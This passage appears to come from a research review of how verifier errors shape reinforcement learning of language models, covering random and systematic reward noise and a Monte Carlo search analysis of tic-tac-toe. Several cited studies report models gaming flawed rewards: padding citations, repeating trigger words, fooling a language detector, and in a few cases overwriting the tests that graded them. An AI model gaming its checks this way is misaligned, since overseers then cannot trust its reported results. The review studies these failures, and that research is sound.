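Rad and colleagues extend the equation to prompts with several right and several wrong approaches. This multiplies the speed by a positive factor but doesn't change the direction. Among the right approaches, the one most common at the start gradually replaces the others, so the model loses variety even with a perfect verifier.

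### The prediction tested on code

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program the model wrote against unit tests, then flipped some verdicts at random, independently for each program, to produce a chosen J. They did five runs at each setting, each with 1,410 updates and no KL penalty. The base model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

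The last column below is a rough prediction, from the equation, of how fast training should go at first compared with a perfect verifier, if the model had the same 12.8% chance of solving each problem.

| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training | Change, in points | Predicted initial speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.52 |
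| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −0.07 |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. A verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the model. At the same J, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their long-run rates, but those rates predict a better result for the verifier with no false negatives, which did worse. A better explanation is that early in training, when most outputs are wrong, a high false positive rate rewards many of them. This raises the standard deviation of the rewards and shrinks the advantage gap.

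The collapse was much larger than the equation predicts. With a J of −0.1, the decline should start at about a fifteenth of the speed of clean learning, yet the model lost nearly all its ability in the time that clean training took to gain eight points. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers. Their software gave zero reward to any answer that hit the length limit, which would lower J further. Some of the collapse may therefore come from unfinished programs, and the tic-tac-toe model's exam scores are open to the same doubt.

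The experiment also did not run long enough to test whether noisy training eventually reaches the same performance as clean training. After two passes through the data, the J = 0.7 model was still 2.2 points behind. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about where the curves would finish.

### When training stops early or holds the model back

Real training runs do end, and many include a KL penalty. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with such a penalty the noise lowers the final accuracy as well as the speed. Let s be the share of right outputs at the point where training settles, s₀ the base model's share and β the strength of the penalty. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, their result amounts to

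$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\sigma}\right)$$

Training multiplies the base model's odds of a right answer by a factor that grows with the advantage gap J/σ and shrinks as the penalty gets stronger. The model ends up better than it started whenever J is above 0, but if J is below 1, it ends up worse than clean training would have made it, even with extra updates.

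Take a model that starts at 50% and a very strong penalty, β = 2. A perfect verifier brings it to 76%, and the verifier with a J of 0.7 from the first table brings it to 68%. With β = 0.05, both end above 99.9%. The proof therefore settles the principle, but in this idealised model the loss is large only when the penalty is strong. (Rad and colleagues reach a compatible result in their own analysis of the KL penalty: it stops the wrong share short of 0 when J is positive, and short of 1 when J is negative.)

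The measured losses are much bigger than this. Gupta and Joshi report that independent random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, depending heavily on the model. Those runs used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, but not clipping, GRPO's usual cap on how far an update can move a token's probability. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy result by about six points, so part of the loss probably reflects the set-up. The remaining loss still counts against "rate, not fate" as practical advice, because a model that learns more slowly ends up worse if the training budget runs out before it catches up.

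### Flipping the rewards of a whole group

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share that the program passes, with a small penalty if the reply contains no code block. Each time a problem came up in the main experiment, they inverted, with some probability, every test result for every output in the group. They scored the model on 90 validation problems with the correct tests.

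The base model's average score was 0.487, and clean training raised it to 0.890. With 5% to 20% of groups inverted, the score stayed within one point of clean training. The loss was 1.4 points at 25%, 2.0 points at 30%, and substantial at 40%. These averages come from only three to six runs per setting, so the true losses could be larger. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Plesner and colleagues now write that their estimates don't establish a general threshold, although other researchers cite the work as showing tolerance of up to 15% noise.

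Inverting every reward in a group is a mild kind of error. Swapping each 0 and 1 reverses the sign of each advantage but keeps its size. If this happens with probability ε, the average advantage is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one, so with 30% inversion it keeps the correct sign and 40% of its size. If all the outputs in a group are right, inversion makes all the rewards zero, and the group still produces no update.

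Flipping outputs one at a time does more damage. If all eight outputs in a group are right and the verifier wrongly rejects one, that output gets an advantage of −2.65, whereas a correct verifier would have given every output an advantage of zero. When each output has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, more than half of all-right groups contain at least one rejection. The resulting errors have no consistent direction, but they add a lot of noise to the updates and become more common as the model improves.

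Plesner and colleagues compared the kinds of flip at a 10% rate, also using a second model, GLM4 9B. The table gives the final validation scores.

| What each flip inverts | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 0.487 | 0.609 |
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's result for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
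| All of one output's results | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test's result for one output | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping single outputs or single results lowered scores by 2.0 to 4.9 points. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Every model trained with noise still finished far above its starting point, although some of that gain came from learning to finish an answer and put it in a code block. The noise did not affect the penalty for a missing code block, so the model learned the correct format even from groups with inverted test results.

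Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 updates and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores for the model kept rising. Both judges approved more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller judge's approvals were less often correct. Each judge was used in only one run and scored only the outputs of the model it was training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Still, training with the smaller judge improved the model at first and then reversed part of the gain, which a fixed positive J does not predict.

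Noise had almost no effect in a small trial on graduate-level science questions. The base model scored 54.0%, compared with 60.0% after clean training and 60.3% after training with 30% of groups inverted. This evidence is weak because each training condition was run only once and clean training improved the score by only six points.

### Forty per cent wrong in maths

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths problems using PPO with no KL penalty. They inverted the rewards for all four answers to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With no rewards inverted, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards inverted on 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2, the peak was still 72.02%. Training collapsed at 50%, where the rewards carry no information.

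They inverted whole questions because they believed that flipping single outputs would only slow learning and hardly affect the final result. Plesner and colleagues' code experiments suggest the opposite, at least for GRPO.

A smaller Qwen model, with three billion parameters, also tolerated 40% inversion, though it learned more slowly. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size to the main one but from a different developer, fell to 0% on MATH-500 when 30% of questions were inverted. J was 0.4, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts slow improvement. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to weak reasoning ability and argue that such models would be of little practical use anyway. This dismisses the failure too quickly, because a model being trained on a new task often starts out weak at it.

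The training algorithm may have contributed. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, so inverting the rewards has no effect on a group of four wrong answers. PPO compares each reward with a second model's prediction, so after inversion all four wrong answers get a higher reward than predicted and become more likely. A weak model produces many such groups, so much of its training signal under PPO would be noise. Lv and colleagues don't test this explanation.

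They also tried reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict human preferences, on open-ended requests. A reward model with 75% accuracy produced almost as good a model as one with 85%, but one with 65% produced a clearly worse model. The less accurate reward models also gave scores that varied less, so accuracy may not fully explain the difference.

### Rewards that carry no information

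Another experiment by Lv and colleagues weakens the case for tolerance made by their first. They stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "first, I need to". Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 70.21%, before the answers grew so long that the software cut them off. Since a reward that ignores correctness can raise accuracy this much, reaching 72% with inverted rewards is weak evidence of how well the model learned from the answers. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to reason during its initial training, and that reasoning can be worth reinforcing even when the final answer is wrong.

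In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues went further and gave Qwen maths models rewards at random. J is 0 for such a reward, yet scores on MATH-500 rose substantially. At face value, this would mean a verifier hardly matters, but researchers have offered several other explanations.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has grown by a set proportion, say 20%. With that cap, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but one at 90% never reaches it, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but the cap trims the upward pushes on rare tokens and not on common ones. The model therefore drifts towards whatever it already does most, and if that is a good way to solve the problem, its accuracy rises. Rad and colleagues' equation leaves clipping out because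 its effect is tiny compared with that of an informative reward. When J is 0, the reward's average effect disappears, so small effects such as clipping can decide the outcome.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that methods using noisy or random rewards improve Qwen2.5 but do not transfer to two other model families, Llama and OLMo. It attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's initial training data. Almost any training that makes such a model more confident could then help it recall answers.

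*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that contamination isn't a sufficient explanation. In its experiments, random rewards improved both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two kinds of task they already handled well. The same rewards didn't help Llama with maths, or either model with hard logic problems. The paper concludes that a model of any family tolerates bad rewards where it is already strong. This conclusion fits Lv and colleagues' results for Qwen and Llama, though contamination could still be one reason a model is strong on a particular test.

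In other experiments with uninformative rewards, Rad and colleagues' coding model gained 0.6 points and Lv and colleagues' maths model collapsed. Zhu and Kang's random answer keys, which almost never produced a reward, also caused a collapse. The outcome at J = 0 seems to depend on the model and the details of the algorithm, so a rise in a Qwen model's maths score after noisy training is weak evidence that the noise was harmless. Rad and colleagues' code experiment is better evidence, because the same model gained almost nothing when the rewards carried no information.

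### Unit tests that accept the same bugs every time

All the controlled experiments so far used artificial errors, most of them drawn afresh for each output or group. With real unit tests, however, if three weak tests miss a bug, they miss it every time the model writes that program, so the errors never average out. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training, and preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses by writing them down before collecting the data.

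Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems in two ways that differed only in the tests. One version used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used the MBPP+ tests, about 105 per problem. Each version had five runs of 400 updates, using GRPO with no KL penalty. Zhang then used MBPP+ tests to score both versions on problems outside the training set.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On the held-out problems, the model trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to treat any loss under 1.5 points as negligible, and the whole interval was well below that limit. The result held in two other model families, and in the main experiment both trained models improved on the base model.

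The stronger tests were probably flawed too. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs in the main experiment that the weak tests rewarded and the stronger tests would have rejected, and could confirm that 47.6% were wrong. At least some of the others were probably acceptable. The stronger tests may therefore have produced more false negatives, which would narrow the gap between the two models.

Even so, the weak tests repeatedly rewarded buggy programs without much visible harm. One reason may be that rewarding a bug that one problem's tests miss teaches the model little that applies to other problems. Another is that the model never learned to seek out such bugs. False positives were as common in the first few updates as later, and they did not increase in a further run twice as long. The base models already produced the same wrong programs before training. Zhang concludes that training rewarded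 existing mistakes and didn't create a new habit of exploiting the tests, but limits the claim to short runs on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

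## The view that the kind of error decides

A third view is that Zhang's weak unit tests did so little damage because of the kind of error they made. One verifier can slow learning while another with the same error rate causes collapse, depending on whether the model can find what the verifier wrongly rewards and repeat it on new problems.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence, from experiments that added errors to a perfect verifier. It distinguishes random errors, which affect right or wrong outputs with a fixed probability, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the question or the output. The rate of random errors stays the same throughout training, but the rate of systematic errors can rise or fall as the model's outputs change, so a rate measured before training may soon be out of date.

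### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly, so Egashira and colleagues could record true accuracy alongside the flawed reward. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a close variant of GRPO. Each run had up to 500 updates, and each update used 64 questions with four answers per question.

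The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions, as the percentage right on the first attempt, for some of the verifiers they tried.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21 | 16 |
| Perfect | 86 | 94 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82 | 87 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84 | 80 |
| Rejects right answers in a common maths format | 85 | 93 |
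| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69 | 54 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64 | 54 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 1 | 2 |

(The base models score 53% and 28% when sampled with less randomness, so part of every gain may come from more consistent answers and not from better arithmetic.)

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo's 14-point shortfall when the verifier rejected half its right answers seems like more than a delay. With the near-miss and "Certainly" verifiers, both models plateaued above where they started but far below the level they reached with clean training. The "python" verifier destroyed the skill. That verifier was almost always correct early in training, because the models rarely wrote the word.

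This collapse is a counterexample to the rule that the sign of J determines the direction of learning. The "python" verifier never rejects a right answer, so J equals 1 minus the false positive rate and can't fall below zero. Yet both models finished far below where they started. Rad and colleagues derived their rule for a verifier that accepts every wrong output with equal probability, whereas this one accepts a wrong output if and only if it contains a particular word.

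Another test shows that verifiers can't be ranked by error rate. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepts near misses on either side of the right answer so that it accepted them on only one side. The new verifier makes strictly fewer mistakes on any set of answers, yet training with it went worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

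### Why one word did more damage than another

"Certainly" and "python" earned the same reward, so the size of the reward can't explain the difference. The models' answers suggest that it came from what each word led the model to write next. A model trained with "Certainly" opened with the word and then did the sum, usually correctly, while a model trained with "python" wrote a short program it couldn't run and made up the output.

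To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t as

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

where S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger and A\* is the advantage a perfect verifier would give. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be more accurate than the others. They measured it for three-word phrases in 10,240 answers from the base model, then trained about 60 models, each with a verifier that accepted anything containing one particular phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

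| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of answers before training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |

Phrases that accompanied wrong answers led to collapse if they were common, while rarer ones died out and did no harm. Phrases that accompanied right answers spread during training and produced a plateau, whether or not they were common at first.

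Gupta and Joshi summarise this as a rule that damage follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors but give no such formula, and their results for the four phrases don't fit it. The products, in the order of the table, are −0.017, −0.008, +0.033 and +0.011. The largest belongs to a phrase that did moderate damage, and the phrase that ruined the model has the second largest.

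How often a trigger is rewarded is a third factor, which the conditional advantage leaves out. When "python" earned its undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training slowed but did not fully collapse, and Qwen's accuracy first fell and then began to recover. At 50%, the models ignored the trigger and learned almost normally. A likely reason is that the model can also earn reward by getting the sum right, which it did about 20% of the time at first and 90% after clean training. As accuracy improves, arithmetic soon earns reward more often than a trigger that works half the time, but it can never overtake a trigger that always works.

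The outcome depends on the model as well as the verifier. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already tuned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the "python" verifier was in effect perfect for it. But rewarding near misses, which had only held back the base models, made this model collapse at every tolerance except the tightest. Egashira and colleagues think it could already produce near misses, so rewarding them taught it nothing useful.

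Systematic false negatives did much less harm, even at extreme rates. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector.

The main outcomes held across three training seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, which is unusually thorough for this literature. With a perfect verifier on every tenth update, the runs that had plateaued improved after a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect verifier on every second update. The researchers trained and tested the models on only one arithmetic task, using verifier errors they wrote themselves.

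### An exact oracle weakened on purpose

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the tic-tac-toe experiment, because it starts from an exact oracle and weakens it in specified ways. In its task, rules allow or block a software agent's action based on ten features of the request, such as the user's role. The model sees the rules, the request and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every smallest set of features that is enough to settle a decision.

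The true reward compares the features in the model's explanation with those sets. Precision, P, is the share of these features that belong to at least one of the sets. Recall, R, is the share of the best-matching set that the explanation covers. The reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues call this a process reward because it scores the reasons as well as the decision. Each explanation still gets a single score, so the experiment doesn't test a sequence of moves.

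After some supervised training on example explanations, they trained Qwen3-4B for 150 updates against each weakened verifier, while the exact oracle also scored every output. The table shows the true score on 96 cases from rule sets the model hadn't seen. Before this training, the score was 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards | Training reward at the end |
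|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 0.932, 0.887 |
| Asks only whether the cited features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 | 1.000, 0.988 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 1.000 |
| Flips 5% of the citations at random | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| Flips 15% of the citations at random | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.515, 0.346 |
| Flips 30% of the citations at random | 0.641 | 0.456 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 | 1.000 |
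| Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 0.619, 0.458 |
| Uses a language model to read the citations | 0.865 | 1.000 |

A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough does not penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad its citations. It went from citing five or six features to about eight. Its training reward rose almost to the maximum, while its true score fell roughly two to three standard errors below the starting point. The recall-only verifier also does not penalize irrelevant features, and training with it led to the same padding.

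By contrast, the verifier with a missing rule gave rewards that were far too low, yet the model trained on them did as well as those trained on exact rewards. The verifier still usually gave the better of two explanations the higher score, and an error that lowers every score equally cancels out of a group-relative update. The verifier that checked only the decision gave identical rewards to whole groups in 137 of the 150 updates, and the model trained with it hardly changed.

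The results for random flips fit the third view less well. Arunkumar and colleagues say that noise "dilutes" training, but flipping 15% of the citations left the model about as far below its starting point as padding did. With ten features, a 15% flip rate alters about 80% of explanations, so the noise was heavier than it sounds. Still, the model got worse even though it could not exploit these errors.

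Their main quantitative claim is that verifiers which overrate explanations on average do more damage than verifiers which underrate them. They measure a verifier's selection error, s, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, and fit

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where damage is the true score lost relative to training on exact rewards, and u is the share of updates in which the rewards within a group differ. The fitted β is 1.81 for overrating verifiers and 0.77 for underrating ones, a ratio of 2.3. Much of that gap comes from u. The overrating verifiers often gave whole groups the same reward, so their damage had to come from fewer updates. Fitting the same published values on s alone gives slopes of about 0.60 and 0.76, which reverses the order. In these runs, then, an overrating verifier did more harm per useful update but not clearly more harm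 per run.

A replication with different software supports the third view better. Three of the verifiers had selection errors of about 0.2 but did different amounts of damage: random flips at 15% lowered performance by 0.02 and 0.01 in two runs, the verifier that invites padding by 0.08 and 0.09, and the recall-only verifier by 0.12. But the damage from padding ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 across ten runs, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't find out why. The kind of error seems to matter, by an amount that depends on training details nobody has identified.

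They did identify one factor, the model's ability. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from another family, lost almost nothing to the padding verifier at first. After longer supervised training it lost 0.09, which suggests that a model has to be competent enough to exploit the error.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the padding model on 80 cases from five real access policies not used in its training. It still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models tested, above the original Qwen3-4B's 0.728, though the margins of error overlap. They describe this as damage that the aggregate score hides. It would be equally fair to say that the habit carried over to a closely related task, where it isn't damage by their own measure.

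Arunkumar and colleagues write that Yuan and colleagues "note the dependence on oracle quality without studying it". This is wrong for the first version of Yuan and colleagues' paper, in which they studied that dependence through a tic-tac-toe ablation. It is fairer to the revised version, although an appendix still analyses how disagreement between verifiers affects the update. Arunkumar and colleagues add a measured error for each weakened oracle, which the tic-tac-toe experiment lacks.

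### How far the pattern holds

Gupta and Joshi sort the literature by kind of error and find roughly the same pattern in verifiers whose errors nobody introduced on purpose. In one study they cite, a language-model judge wrongly favoured stock opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became one such phrase. In another, five of ten training runs on maths collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Not all models find such weaknesses. When models could overwrite the tests that graded them, only two of eight learned to do so without having seen examples.

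Proponents of this view use the same distinction to reconcile the "good enough" and "destructive" papers. Plesner et al. and Lv et al. flipped rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. This difference explains much of the conflict between the papers.

Two cases don't fit this sorting neatly, however. Gupta and Joshi place Zhu and Kang's wrong labels among the errors that a model cannot exploit, but the confirmation-bias loop that Zhu and Kang describe looks a lot like a model finding and repeating what the verifier wrongly rewards. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random flips, where the pattern predicts a delay.

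The error rate still matters too. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison of maths judges in which those with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. They call accuracy a coarse guide to the direction of training, which is still useful to someone choosing a verifier.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 58 studies, 46 train a model, and 44 of those use a Qwen model. The trained models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, most tasks are mathematical, and several of the central results come from one training run or one pairing of model and judge. Gupta and Joshi write that there are no training studies yet of verifiers for agentic tasks, where a model acts over many steps. They don't cite the paper by Yuan and colleagues, which includes a small study of this kind, an ablation on tic-tac-toe.

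### Whether anyone can tell the kind in advance

The most serious objection is that researchers often classify an error after seeing its effect, so the classification can't explain that effect. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable "when the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it". In practice, people usually discover that the policy can do this by training the model and watching it collapse.

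The arithmetic experiments partly answer this, since Egashira and colleagues measured each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage before they trained on it. But they needed a perfect verifier to compute the conditional advantage, and they already knew which phrase would trigger the error. A team with a real verifier has neither a perfect verifier nor that knowledge. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the effects are hard to predict.

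*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) addresses the harder problem of predicting which weakness of a language-model judge a model will exploit first. It groups wrong answers into families and counts a family as exploited when the share of the model's outputs that are wrong answers from that family and accepted by the judge is at least five percentage points higher than at the start in two consecutive tests. Measuring the rise from the start is sensible because it keeps the judge's initial mistakes from counting as exploitation. The main experiment has 36 runs, but the comparison of prediction methods uses only the 12 in which a family met this standard, which is a small sample for choosing between them.

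The other gap is in the theory. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has extended the J analysis to errors that a model can exploit under group-relative updates. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, supply part of what is missing. They assume that the verifier never rejects a right output and stays fixed, and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Outputs then fall into three groups: right outputs (G), wrong outputs that the verifier accepts (H) and rejected outputs (N). Let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which to change the model's parameters to make each group more likely. The share q grows exactly when

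$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The left-hand term is positive if learning to produce right outputs instead of rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right outputs. The right-hand term is never negative and grows with q, so an increase in accepted errors can lead to further increases.

In the simplest case, each group has one parameter of its own that sets its probability. The left-hand term is then −1 and the right-hand term is 2q, so the errors become more common only if they already make up more than half of the accepted outputs. This helps explain why a trigger's initial frequency mattered so much in the arithmetic task. A real model shares its parameters between all its outputs, so the threshold can be much lower or higher.

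For a single question and a large group of answers, GRPO only divides this gradient by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the speed of the update but not its direction. Across many questions, the division gives extra weight to those where the verifier accepts nearly all or almost none of the answers. This weighting could make the model better or worse, and Moya and colleagues' condition doesn't cover it.

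They also prove that it is impossible to tell from the record of training (the outputs, verdicts and gradients) which accepted outputs are wrong, or whether any are. Two verifiers that gave the same verdicts would leave the same record, even if one was always right. Finding out requires checking some accepted outputs against an independent source of truth.

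## What kind of error a search with too few simulations makes

A program can solve tic-tac-toe completely, so we can independently check a search's verdicts and work out what mistakes a 100-simulation search is likely to make. The three views differ on how those mistakes matter. If the amount of error determines the outcome, only the share of wrong verdicts matters. If the sign of J determines it, the model trained with N = 100 should have got worse only if the search rewarded unsound moves more readily than sound ones. If the kind of error determines it, the search must have been wrong in a consistent way that the model could learn.

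A move is sound if it keeps the best result available under perfect play. A move's value is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, from the perspective of the player choosing it.

### Luck in the simulated games

A search values a move by averaging simulated games, and an average of a few games can mislead by luck. This is sampling error. Suppose a search splits N simulations evenly between the nine opening moves, so that each average rests on N/9 games. If the results have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(18/N). For two moves whose true averages differ by 0.2, the chance that the search ranks the worse one higher is

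$$P(\text{misranking}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{18/N}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At N = 100 the standard error is 0.42, so the gap between the moves is less than half a standard error, and the search gets the order wrong 32% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues rewarded only the top move, so a move had to beat all its rivals to earn a reward. The last two columns of the table assume one sound move that is 0.2 better than each of eight equal rivals.

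| N | Games per move | Two moves in the wrong order | Sound move comes top | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 32% | 26% | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 7% | 72% | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | about 1 in a million | almost always | 1.00 |

The calculation is much simplified. The gap of 0.2 is only an illustration, but the spread of 1 is about right, since games between two random players have a standard deviation of 0.89. Later positions have fewer legal moves, so each move gets more games. With five moves and N = 100, the misranking rate falls to 26%. A real search also gives more simulations to promising moves instead of splitting them evenly, which makes the comparison between the leading candidates more reliable than in the table. The formula treats the averages as fixed, but in a real search they shift as the tree grows.

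Even so, the table resembles the ablation, in which going from 100 to 1,000 simulations made a large difference and going to 10,000 made very little. But it doesn't reproduce the fall below the base model. J is positive in every row, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that the model trained with N = 100 would learn slowly, whereas it got worse.

### A losing move that random games favour

Simulating more games doesn't help if the simulated games are a poor guide to a move's strength. In the simplest version of the search, both sides play these games at random, so a move that tends to beat random play scores well even if a careful opponent can refute it.

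Take a position where X holds two opposite corners and O holds the centre. It is O's turn.

```
 X | 2 | 3
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | X
```

If O takes the corner at 3, O threatens to complete the diagonal at 7. X blocks there, which creates two threats, at 4 and 8. O can stop only one, so X wins.

If O takes the edge at 2 instead, O threatens 8 and X blocks. This threatens 7, so O blocks and threatens 3. X blocks and threatens 6. O blocks and threatens 4, and X fills that last square for a draw. By symmetry, both free corners lose and all four edges draw.

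Random games rank these moves in the wrong order. After the corner move, the players can fill the five remaining squares in 120 orders. O wins 53.3% of these games and X wins 36.7%, which gives the corner a value of 1/6. After the edge move, O wins 50% and X wins 40%, which gives the edge a value of 1/10. Playing more random games from these two positions, however many, would not correct the ranking, because the corner's true average is higher.

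The result occurs because a random opponent plays X's block only one time in five, and the corner does very well when X doesn't block.

| O's move | Perfect play | Random games | Random games after X blocks | Random games after X's other replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | −1 | 1/6 | −1/2 | 1/3 |
| Edge | 0 | 1/10 | −1/3 | 5/24 |

A search that assumed X would play its best reply would therefore rank the edge higher. Monte Carlo tree search reaches this ranking gradually, by sending more simulations through the replies that work for X. If the same share of simulations goes through the block after either move, the edge ranks above the corner once that share exceeds three-sevenths.

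How soon this happens depends on the selection rule. The rough estimate here assumes the UCT rule with its textbook constant, an even split of simulations between O's six moves, and random-game values for everything after X's reply. At N = 100, the smaller budget in the ablation, the losing corner move and the drawing edge move both have a value of about 0.06, so the search can't distinguish them. At N = 1,000, the larger budget, the edge leads by about 0.1 and the search avoids the trap. Some implementations also record wins and losses that the search has proved, which would reveal the trap with fewer simulations.

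This example shows how the bias arises, but it doesn't establish that Yuan and colleagues' oracle made this mistake. The weakness is well known. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews earlier work on UCT's tendency to misjudge "shallow traps", positions that the opponent can win by a short forced sequence. It also cites a study which concluded that random playouts work well only where payoffs vary smoothly across the game. Payoffs don't vary smoothly in the tic-tac-toe position, where one missed block turns a win into a loss.

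A search with too few simulations systematically overrates moves that depend on the opponent missing something, and a model could learn to play that way. Yuan and colleagues tested their models against a strong opponent that would rarely miss anything.

### Nine sound openings and one reward

All nine opening squares are sound, because each leads to a draw under perfect play. An oracle that rewards only the highest value will usually reward one opening and give the other eight nothing. More simulations don't solve this, because the true values are equal and the ranking depends on the small differences that remain in the averages.

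When every move is sound, the oracle can't reward a wrong one and J is undefined. The reward can only train the model to prefer one good opening to another. With many simulations, the search may rank the same opening first nearly every time, so the model narrows its play without playing worse. With few simulations, the top opening changes from search to search, and the rewards for openings are mostly noise.

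Ties matter more where some moves are unsound. If an exact oracle rewards one of k sound moves at random, each sound move earns the reward with probability 1/k and unsound moves never earn it, so J is 1/k. In the position above, four edges draw, so an oracle with unlimited simulations and no rule for ties would have a J of 0.25. A rule that accepted all four would raise J to 1 without extra simulations.

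The revised version of the paper contains indirect evidence that rejecting sound moves is tolerable. All three of its oracles accept every move tied for the highest priority, but the Sudoku oracle also ranks correct moves against each other. It rewards a correct digit in a forced cell or, if no cell is forced, in one of the cells with the fewest remaining options. Any other correct digit earns 0, and a wrong digit earns −1. The model trained with this oracle still went from solving no puzzles to solving 80.6% of them, compared with 29.0% for outcome rewards. However, the Sudoku reward still distinguished rejected correct moves from mistakes, which the 1-or-0 reward in tic-tac-toe did not.

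### Why being right 70% of the time can be worse than chance

Suppose a position has m legal moves, of which k are sound, and the oracle rewards one. If the rewarded move is sound with probability p, and the oracle favours no particular move within either group, then

$$J = \frac{p}{k} - \frac{1-p}{m-k}$$

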